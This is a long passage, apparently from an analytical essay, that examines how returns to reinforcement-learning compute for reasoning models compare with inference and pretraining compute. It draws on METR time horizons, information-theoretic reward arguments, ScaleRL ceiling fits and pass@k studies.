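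Uncertainty about how much RL compute each model used weakens these comparisons as evidence. OpenAI reported the tenfold increase from o1 to o3, but called it training compute, and outsiders concluded that it meant RL compute. OpenAI disclosed no such figure for GPT-5. Ord inferred a tenfold increase over o3 because that would fit the pattern, so the GPT-5 comparison cannot also confirm the pattern. If GPT-5 used only three times as much RL compute as o3, a tenfold increase in RL compute would be worth as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. If GPT-5 used a hundred times as much, the RL increase would be worth about a quarter as much as the inference increase.

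Finished models also improve for reasons other than RL compute, such as better pretraining and better data, so crediting the whole threefold saving to RL overstates its returns.

From o3 to GPT-5, the horizon on METR's original task suite rose by a little over half a doubling. The increase in RL compute between the two models is undisclosed, and the implied returns depend heavily on it. If RL compute rose tenfold, as Ord assumed, and nothing else helped, a full doubling would have taken about 55 times the RL compute, and a doubling every 3.6 months would have required RL compute to grow more than 600,000-fold a year. No developer has increased RL compute anywhere near that fast, yet horizons have kept growing. Either GPT-5 used much less additional RL compute than Ord assumed, or the later gains came largely from other sources or better RL methods. The estimated horizons are too uncertain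 to take the factor of 55 literally, but it would have to be far too high for RL compute alone to account for the trend.

### How the estimate reaches a million

Ord uses OpenAI's models to compare RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites two estimates that 100 times more training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute. By the square-root rule, matching that gain with RL takes 1,000², or a million, times the RL compute.

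The million comes from squaring the rate at which training compute replaces inference compute, so any error in that rate is squared too. One of Ord's two sources gives a noticeably lower rate. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned through AlphaZero, in which a program improves by playing against itself and searching ahead through possible moves. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and varied how many positions they could search before each move. On a 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times more compute during play. At that rate, 100 times more training compute would replace about 225 times more compute during play, not 1,000, and squaring 225 gives about 50,000 instead of a million.

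Ord's other source is a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reports that they declined to give one general number. Their rule of thumb was that saving one order of magnitude of training or inference compute takes somewhat more than one order of the other. The rates they found depend on the technique. For tree search of the kind Jones used, 1.6 orders of magnitude of training traded against 1.6 of inference. Generating many answers and picking a correct one could replace 3 orders of training with 6 of inference when answers were easy to check, but at most 1 order of training with 1.45 of inference when they were hard to check.

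A newer estimate comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups models by training compute and compares the tokens they needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. One group needed 1.6 million tokens, while a group with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. The paper gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. Models with less training compute are also usually smaller and use less compute per token, so the difference in inference compute is probably smaller still.

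Ord had earlier used a much wider range in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he assumed that ten times the inference compute was worth between 0.5 and 1 order of magnitude of pretraining. The table applies each rate to a GPT-sized step. The last column shows the result if the RL slope were twice as steep, which would make RL compute and inference compute equally effective.

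| Exchange rate | Inference compute worth 100× training | RL compute needed, by Ord's rule | RL compute needed, with twice the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, board game | 225× | 50,000× | 225× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 210× | 43,000× | 210× |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 630× | 400,000× | 630× |
| Ord, November 2025 | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1,000× |
| Ord's earlier range | 100× to 10,000× | 10,000× to 100,000,000× | 100× to 10,000× |

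Most of these multiples are out of reach for any developer in the near future. But a multiple of a few hundred leads to very different expectations about the next several years than a multiple of a million, and the published curves can't be used to determine which is right.

Jones's result also complicates Ord's argument because AlphaZero is itself a form of RL, so the training compute in that experiment was RL compute. Increasing it tenfold had the same effect as increasing inference compute 15-fold, compared with threefold for o1. RL therefore does not always give poor returns. Hex is a small game with exact rules, and the search gives the network a better move to learn from at every turn, whereas a reasoning model may get a single score for thousands of tokens. Still, the comparison suggests that the returns depend heavily on how developers set up the training.

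### Why poor returns do not mean that RL should stop

Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Even if that is right, a developer may want to increase RL compute a great deal, because one training run benefits every later use of the model.

Epoch AI's analysis of compute allocation includes a short derivation that shows how far to go. Let *T* be the compute spent on training and *I* the compute spent on all uses of the model together. If *β* orders of magnitude of training compute can replace *α* orders of inference compute, then a developer can move between the two without changing performance. The total after a move of size *t* is

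$$T\cdot 10^{-\beta t} + I\cdot 10^{\alpha t}$$

If the current mix already minimizes this total, the total's derivative is zero at *t* = 0, so *αI* = *βT*.

Epoch AI applied this to training as a whole, but it also applies to RL compute if pretraining stays fixed. Under Ord's rule, two orders of magnitude of RL compute replace one of inference compute, so *β* is 2 and *α* is 1. The mix that uses the least compute then has *I* = 2*T*, with a third going to RL and two thirds to inference.

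If a developer has used 10 units of compute on RL and expects to use 1,000 running the model, raising RL to 100 units would let the model reach the same performance with about 316 units of inference compute. Total compute would fall from 1,010 units to 416. More RL reduces total compute until RL compute reaches half of inference compute, and that limit rises as more people use the model.

Ord also considers early RL very good value. His pessimism is about later scaling, when RL is no longer a small part of the training budget and each further tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total cost of training almost tenfold. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 version of the argument, Ord expected one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times.

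A year later METR still measured fast growth, so anyone who took Ord's argument to predict a stall in 2026 would have been wrong. The growth does not refute his forecast, though, because he never translated a jump into hours of task length, and developers may have spent the year using up the last cheap increases in RL compute.

### Better methods since o3

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most detailed published reply. Epoch AI finds the comparison of slopes interesting but objects that it relies on few data points, that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and that such trends are often sensitive to details outsiders cannot see.

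The complaint about the axes is only partly right. Ord's November version includes a copy of the o1 charts with relative values, which confirms that both axes cover a factor of 100. The charts still don't show the absolute amount of RL compute, which matters for predicting when RL will become expensive but not for the ratio of the slopes. The shortage of data is a better objection, since both training curves come from one company and one mathematics exam.

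More importantly, Epoch AI argues that RL methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. In one set of controlled experiments, a newer training recipe gained more than twice as much accuracy as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling OpenAI's slope would make scaling RL compute as effective as scaling inference compute. The experiments show that the slope can change a lot, but they don't establish the current slope. They used far less compute than o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its original method was as inefficient as GRPO.

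Developers also had little reason to make RL efficient in 2024, when it was a tiny part of the cost of training. Epoch AI expects that better and more varied training tasks have since improved the returns. It adds that much of the RL effort after o3 went into new subjects rather than into pushing mathematics and coding as far as possible. AIME scores would not show any gains from that work, and those gains could well include better performance on the multi-step software tasks that METR measures.

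Newer models need far fewer tokens for the same result. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. That is nearly a ninefold reduction in eight months, compared with the threefold reductions between the models Ord examined. The two models probably differ in size and in many other ways, so RL can explain only part of the reduction.

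Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's argument. It agrees that adding inference compute is often more efficient than doing more RL for tasks that a model can already solve with enough thinking. It also agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs well.

### Tasks that extra thinking cannot reach

An exchange rate between RL and inference compute makes sense only where both can produce the same result. Taken literally, Ord's rule implies that a reasoning model with 10,000 times less RL could match the finished model if it had 100 times the inference compute. That would require its performance to keep improving with more tokens over that whole range. If its performance levels off first, more tokens can't make up the difference, and RL helps more than the slopes suggest.

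Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns to inference tokens in models from every period examined. More training compute gave higher scores at any token budget, and the best scores needed a lot of both. How steeply scores rise with extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on the same day, but the larger had about nine times the training compute. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one, while on a customer-service benchmark the smaller one gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greatest on harder benchmarks.

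The UK AI Security Institute tested token budgets more systematically. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, the same tools and very large token budgets on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and in the other, only that its answer had been saved. When the conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. The paper also uses results from two cybersecurity tests that the institute had run on an overlapping group of models.

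They divided the improvement between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve at all, how many tokens it needed to solve them, and how consistently it solved them. A task counted as solvable only if at least two separate attempts succeeded. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, and the newly solved tasks were generally harder. Consistency improved on five benchmarks, while tokens per solved task fell on only four.

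On FrontierMath, newer models seem to do more than match older ones with fewer tokens. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving, so more tokens would probably not have let the older models catch up. This pattern is harder to explain if a new generation is simply equivalent to giving the old one three times as many tokens. Some newly solved tasks are consistent with that equivalence, because an older model might have solved them with a budget larger than the test allowed.

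The study cannot show that RL was responsible, because successive models also differ in pretraining and data. But it is relevant to what can be inferred about time horizons from the AIME slopes. METR checks that each model has enough tokens, so a horizon mostly reflects the level at which performance flattens out. Ord's slopes come from the steep middle of the curve, where extra tokens still make a large difference. RL could therefore raise horizons a lot even if it is an inefficient way to improve scores on tasks already within reach.

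Ord answers that reaching the higher limits still costs money, because a model that can now finish a longer task usually has to write more tokens to do it, and someone pays for them each time. Epoch AI largely agrees, since harder tasks often take more steps however the model was trained. They disagree mainly about whether to count an improvement as a gain from RL when it also requires longer reasoning, and less about what RL does.

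### What larger token budgets add

Extra tokens produced much smaller gains in the McFadyen study than they did for o1 on AIME. The researchers compared their own large budgets with the largest that other evaluators typically use. Each average gain can be compared with Ord's 30 points after dividing it by the increase in budget, measured in orders of magnitude.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
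|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Even the smallest budgets were large, so most curves were probably past their steepest part. The researchers also limited thinking to 16,000 tokens per model call, so the extra tokens went to more steps and more attempts, whereas o1 used extra tokens mainly to think longer before giving a single answer.

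Even so, the results suggest that Ord's comparison would be more favorable to RL on long software tasks. RL seems weak next to inference compute on AIME because inference compute raises scores so much there. On SWE-Bench Pro, doubling an already large inference budget adds almost nothing, so RL would need only a small gain to be the better use of compute.

The study also suggests that larger budgets do not explain all of the growth in horizons. On both software benchmarks, newer models solved more tasks than older ones at the same maximum budget, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they solved. The first reasoning models improved mainly by using far more tokens, but that pattern does not seem to have simply repeated with each generation.

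Some of the gains at large budgets depend on conditions that a real user cannot provide. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it was not. A correct answer also counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. In ordinary use nobody tells the model when to stop, so the same number of tokens would usually improve results less.

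### Horizons without written reasoning

Testing models without written reasoning also shows how much they depend on it. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), before their answers. The questions covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other subjects, and some tasks had several steps.

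The researchers then fitted METR's logistic curve to the results. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

They also measured difficulty without using how long people take. For each question, they took the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini used to reach the right answer in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens without writing out any reasoning itself, and that figure had doubled every 437 days.

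Ward and colleagues' trend separated from METR's after GPT-4. They attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they believe has produced most of the gains since then. Their explanation agrees with Ord's first argument and rests on far more models and benchmarks. A model that can do several hours' work with a long chain of written reasoning, but only three minutes' worth without one, clearly depends on that chain.

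Subtracting the growth rate of horizons without written reasoning from METR's recent growth rate is not a valid way to estimate how much written reasoning contributes. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to 3.3 doublings a year, and horizons without written reasoning double about once a year, so the subtraction would attribute about 70% of the growth to written reasoning.

METR's rate of 3.6 months describes recent models, while the 373 days covers models going back to GPT-2. METR's own fit from 2019 to November 2025 gives 196 days, which lies inside the interval for horizons without written reasoning, so the difference between the two human-time trends over the full period is not statistically clear. The measure based on o3-mini's tokens has a narrower interval, but it is in different units and leaves out the uncertainty in the token counts.

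The tasks also differ, since METR's are mainly software projects, whereas most of the 43 benchmarks consist of questions a person could answer with pencil, paper and a calculator. The researchers had measured human times for some of these questions and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for many others. The doubling time was similar when they kept only the questions with measured times, but three minutes on this mixture of questions is not equivalent to three minutes on METR's suite. Preventing reasoning models from reasoning may also be unfamiliar to them and lower their performance below their real ability. If so, the test underestimates recent models most and makes growth look slower than it is.

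The growth in METR's trend that disappears without written reasoning would not equal RL's contribution, even with identical tasks and periods. GPT-5.5 went through RL too, and some of what it learned may improve its immediate answers. Larger models and better pretraining also improve immediate answers, and Epoch AI's impression is that RL is not the main cause of that improvement. Better pretraining also makes each step in a chain of written reasoning more reliable, which allows longer chains to succeed, so part of the growth that disappears could be due to pretraining.

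The effects of better training and longer reasoning also multiply. Suppose an agent needs 100 correct steps to finish a task, and better training raises its reliability from 98% to 99% per step. Its chance of finishing rises from 13% to 37%. On a one-step task, the same improvement adds one percentage point. If we measured the effect of training on short answers and subtracted it from the total gain, we would attribute nearly all of the gain to longer reasoning, even though the number of steps stayed the same and only the training had improved.

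## What controlled training experiments show about RL scaling

Researchers who train their own models can change one thing at a time, which outsiders cannot do with OpenAI's published curves, but they work with smaller models and much shorter tasks. In their experiments, a given model's performance improves fairly predictably with RL and then plateaus at a level that depends on the model, its pretraining and the training method. None of these researchers measured how much RL compute it takes to double a time horizon. The best available guide to that is a theoretical argument about how much a model can learn from a reward.

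### How much a pass-or-fail reward can teach

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford AIGI, 2025) measures the training signal in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much per token in pretraining. A model that already knows a lot about language can partly guess the next token, so Ord estimates that it learns only about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

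A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information, and only after it has written a whole attempt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a later version wrote about 23,000. One bit spread over 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that o3 would write a million output tokens per attempt on the longest software tasks it could manage, which would reduce the information to a millionth of a bit per token. Pretraining would then supply about three million times as much information per token.

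Even one bit is a maximum. If the model passes with probability *p*, the average information in the result is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a pass rate of 50%, each attempt provides exactly 1 bit. At 10%, it provides 0.47 bits. At 1%, the two terms are about 0.066 and 0.014, for a total of 0.08 bits. The total is so low because the developer could have predicted nearly every failure. The formula is symmetrical, so a model that passes 99% of the time also gets 0.08 bits per attempt.

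The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, explains why low pass rates are a bigger problem than the formula suggests. If each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much as going from 1 in 10 to nearly always. A model therefore spends most of the climb at pass rates where a reward carries almost no information. The updates are also noisy, because most batches contain no successes and a rare success has a huge effect.

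*CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) estimates that a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries may need 10,000 or more attempts per training step for a stable update. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1.6%.

### Why longer tasks make each reward more expensive

If attempts lengthen in proportion to the task, doubling the task length doubles the number of tokens the model generates before it gets a reward. The reward still carries at most one bit. For attempts of *n* tokens, and a fixed cost per token,

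$$\frac{\text{reward bits}}{\text{compute}} \propto \frac{H(p)}{n}$$

so the reward bits per unit of compute halve each time the task length doubles. Training on tasks ten times as long, which is about a year's growth at the recent pace, gives a tenth of the information for the same compute.

Each new token takes slightly more compute than the last, because a language model refers back to all the earlier tokens when it writes one. According to *Reasoning Cache* (2026), the compute for generating long attempts in standard RL grows with the square of their length, so the bits per unit of compute fall to a quarter each time the length doubles. Developers can avoid the extra compute by having the model periodically summarise its work and continue from the summary. *Reasoning Cache* uses this approach to train on short attempts while letting the finished model reason for much longer.

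Nobody knows how many bits of reward it takes to double a time horizon. If the number stayed constant, each doubling would need twice as much compute as the last, or four times as much in the quadratic case. With a doubling every 3.6 months, RL compute would have to grow about 10-fold or 100-fold a year, respectively. Ten-fold is about the increase OpenAI disclosed between o1 and o3. This theory predicts that compute requirements will keep rising, but the 10-fold case is much less discouraging than Ord's comparison of slopes.

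An older experiment offers some support for the milder version. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained small networks to label handwritten digits, rewarding each correct label. They varied how far back training spread the credit for each reward, from 1 step to 256. Lengthening this horizon mostly changed the coefficient of the fitted power law and not the exponent, so learning took some multiple more compute, but further compute still helped at about the same rate. The exponent seemed to fall slightly in one fit, which Hilton and colleagues attributed to networks that had not trained for long enough. Labelling digits is also a very artificial example of a long task, since a mistake on one digit has no effect on the next.

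### Why the argument may overstate the problem

Counting the bits a model receives in training ignores how relevant they are to the task. Ord acknowledges this, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes relevance the main explanation for RL's success. In coding, the single bit of reward is entirely about whether the code passes a test, which has little to do with most of what a model learns from predicting text. RL often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be impossible in pretraining. It also usually works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

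The essay is explicitly speculative and accepts part of Ord's conclusion. A few bits of well-targeted information are enough only if the pretrained model is already close to the behaviour the developer wants. Developers therefore add "mid-training", which is more next-token prediction on data that resembles the target tasks, so that the model sometimes succeeds before RL begins. So some of the resources needed to reach longer horizons may go into other stages of training. Ord similarly argues that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth, and that the shortage of information leads to less improvement on everything else.

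More detailed rewards would also help. A score with many possible values can carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits. Grading separate parts of a task looks more promising, because the information per token need not fall if the number of parts a grader can check grows in proportion to the task's length.

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) tests a method of this kind. The model grades its worst attempts subtask by subtask, reflects on what went wrong and tries again from the point of failure. On three short tasks, each training step took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as in ordinary RL. On ScienceWorld, where an attempt takes about 33 turns, a step took 11% less time. The reward comparison is less useful because it gives both methods the same number of steps, not the same amount of compute. An attempt at ScienceWorld is also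 only about 4,000 tokens long, so it is not comparable in length to a day of programming.

Developers could also train on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over to long ones. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99.3% of the time, so it completes the task about half the time. One reward for the whole attempt carries 1 bit. If a program could grade each step as a separate task, each reward would carry only 0.06 bits, because the model nearly always passes. But the same compute would produce 100 of these rewards, or 6 bits in total. Ord is right that easy tasks carry little information, but in this example the shorter attempts more than make up for it.

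This works only for skills used in short tasks. Those skills probably don't include realising in the sixth hour that a decision from the first hour was wrong.

### Fitting a ceiling to an RL run

The largest public study of how RL scales in language models is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rates:

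$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*C* is RL compute and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the performance ceiling, the score the curve approaches as compute increases. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours with a recipe called ScaleRL, which combines methods from earlier work. Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. They repeated this with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, fitting the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicting up to 45,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted to the same part of the 100,000 GPU-hour run, it predicted that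 the model would eventually solve every problem, while the S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%.

The table shows values for this run, calculated from the published parameters *A* = 0.645, *C*<sub>mid</sub> = 10,909 and *B* = 1.70. The last column is based on the illustrative assumption that the model started at 30%.

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain | Pass rate if the start was 30% |
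|---|---|---|
| 10,909 | 50% | 47.3% |
| 25,000 | 80% | 57.7% |
| 50,000 | 93% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% | 63.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 64.5% |

Going from about 11,000 GPU-hours to 100,000 adds more than 16 points, while the next tenfold increase adds less than one. An S-shaped curve is almost straight near its middle when plotted on a logarithmic axis, so OpenAI's straight lines for o1 are compatible with a ceiling at higher compute. They are also compatible with no ceiling below 100%, and two orders of magnitude of compute are too few to distinguish the two possibilities.

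A ceiling of this kind applies to one model, trained in one way on one set of problems. Changing any of these gives a new curve, as the fitted values for four ScaleRL runs show:

| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Same model, attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Same model, larger batches | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
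| Llama 4 Scout | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer attempts and larger batches both raised the ceiling but took about four times as much compute to reach the midpoint. A developer who compared the runs after a few thousand GPU-hours would have chosen the settings with lower ceilings. The larger model had the highest ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute the smaller model used. These differences are probably real, because three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other.

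### Which choices moved the ceiling

In the early experiments, the formula for turning rewards into updates and numerical precision both had large effects on the ceiling. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

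Other choices mainly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling. Khatri and colleagues include in this group how to average over attempts of different lengths, how to rescale rewards, which problems to drop once they become easy, and how to penalise long answers. Their summary also lists the method for running generation and training in parallel as a matter of speed, but an appendix describes it as one of the few choices that shift the ceiling. When they reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, all the ceilings stayed within two points of each other. A single weak component may therefore matter much less when the rest of the recipe is good.

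If a rounding problem can lower final performance by nine points, part of the improvement in RL since o1 probably came from fixing such faults, and those gains can't be repeated.

### Varying pretraining and RL together

Khatri and colleagues took the pretrained model as given, but developers can also improve that model, so they must decide how to divide a budget between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, answered this question for a small chess setting where they could test many combinations. They built models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, using a standard language-model design but a vocabulary of 81 chess tokens instead of words. The models first learned to predict moves in human games, then learned to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally underwent RL on chess puzzles.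 A model got a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

For their law of RL returns, Shen and colleagues used a straight line on a logarithmic axis, since most runs were too short to show a ceiling:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

*L* is the model's error at the end of pretraining, *N* its number of parameters, *T* the number of pretraining tokens and *C*<sub>ref</sub> a fixed reference amount of compute. A lower *L* predicted better performance at a given level of RL compute, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pretrained on more tokens also tended to have a steeper slope *g*, meaning they gained more points from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

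The best share of compute for RL therefore depended on the size of the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Extrapolating the fitted law across model sizes gave a best share of about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Starting RL early, from a weakly pretrained model, was a poor choice on a small budget.

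The researchers then looked for the same pattern in text. They pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text, and started RL from 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Again, longer pretraining led to better results and a steeper slope. This was a small check in one subject, but it suggests that the slope for o1 is not a constant of RL, and that a newer base model could improve more from the same increase in RL compute.

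### Scaling laws from small game-playing networks

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind researchers in October, reports experiments on small networks trained from scratch to play Starpilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. The experiments did not include language models, so they are less direct evidence on the subject than the paper's title might suggest. At the largest budget in the tests of model size, the best network used 369 million operations per frame of Starpilot and 27 million per frame of Craftax, whereas training a language model with 8 billion parameters takes about 48 billion operations per token.

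The scaling laws were fitted to runs of up to 10<sup>17</sup> operations and tested at ten and a hundred times that much compute. The best network size grew as compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, so with ten times the compute, the best network was about 2.7 times as large. The exponents for the best batch size were 0.39 in Starpilot and 0.26 in Craftax.

Zheng and colleagues measured performance with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, because game scores rose too unevenly to predict. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it on about four in five levels.

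At ten times the fitted budgets, the predicted win rates were off by about 6 percentage points. At a hundred times those budgets, the agents fell about 80 Elo points short of the prediction in both games, an error of about 11 percentage points in win rate. Even so, the larger Craftax run reached 54% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the best earlier published result.

At one stage in Craftax, tripling the compute made a smaller network better than a larger one. The agents had learned to fight enemies for rewards, and then learned to enter a dungeon, which gives a larger reward and does not require fighting. The researchers think the new skill displaced the old one, so the agent no longer needed a bigger network, and a smaller one could play more games for the same compute. They conclude that a single scaling law probably does not hold for every RL environment. A collection of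 software tasks could contain many such transitions, and averaging across the tasks could smooth out the jumps.

These results support the general idea that RL can improve steadily over several orders of magnitude, but the exponents are almost no help in predicting how a pretrained language model will respond to more RL.

### Does RL add abilities or make existing ones reliable?

These studies all measure how often a model succeeds, but researchers also disagree about whether RL lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They test this with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts (ordinary accuracy is pass@1).

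RL can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and RL raises this to 40% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy rises from 2% to 20%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

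*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models of up to 32 billion parameters with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In all three areas, the RL-trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. On the hardest solvable questions in one set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 25 right at least once, and the researchers found a valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

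Several later experiments found similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such declines to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. On these problems, RL can reinforce a wrong approach before the model has sampled the right one often enough.

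In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which decisions RL changes. They had a base model with 4 billion parameters answer AIME problems, but wherever its top choice of token differed from the RL-trained version's, they used the RL-trained version's token instead. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of RL's accuracy gain. Forcing the answer to begin with "Alright" was enough to recover 35% of the gain.

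Each token borrowed from the RL-trained model affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and the answers became nearly twice as long, so the result does not show that RL taught the model almost nothing. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers did not reproduce the gain, so RL had done more than strengthen existing preferences. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems, against 61.4% for the RL-trained model. This suggests that the loss of variety is a side effect that better methods could avoid.

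Supporters of longer training cite ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies that its base model did not have. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RL fails to expand a model's range because the model never solves problems just beyond its reach, so they provide no training signal. A curriculum, which adjusts the difficulty of problems as the model improves, can provide that signal.

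Chen and colleagues overcame the same obstacle by adding worked solutions. They showed a very weak model, with half a billion parameters, several solutions to each problem until it succeeded at least 5% of the time, and then started RL. Its accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 2.6% to 14.2%, while the ScaleRL recipe without the extra solutions reached 5.8%. However, a much stronger model had written some of those solutions, so the method is partly teaching by example. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can add new abilities, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

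In the chess experiments, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. For all but the smallest models, accuracy rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat. "Sharpening" therefore describes much, but not all, of what RL does in small experiments.

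### Why reliability matters more on long tasks

The distinction between new abilities and better reliability becomes less important as tasks get longer. Suppose a base model gets each step of another 100-step task right 90% of the time. It completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the rate to 99% per step, the model completes the task 37% of the time. The model could already do every step, but it can now complete a task that was out of reach in practice. METR's horizons would rise too, because they depend on average success over separate runs.

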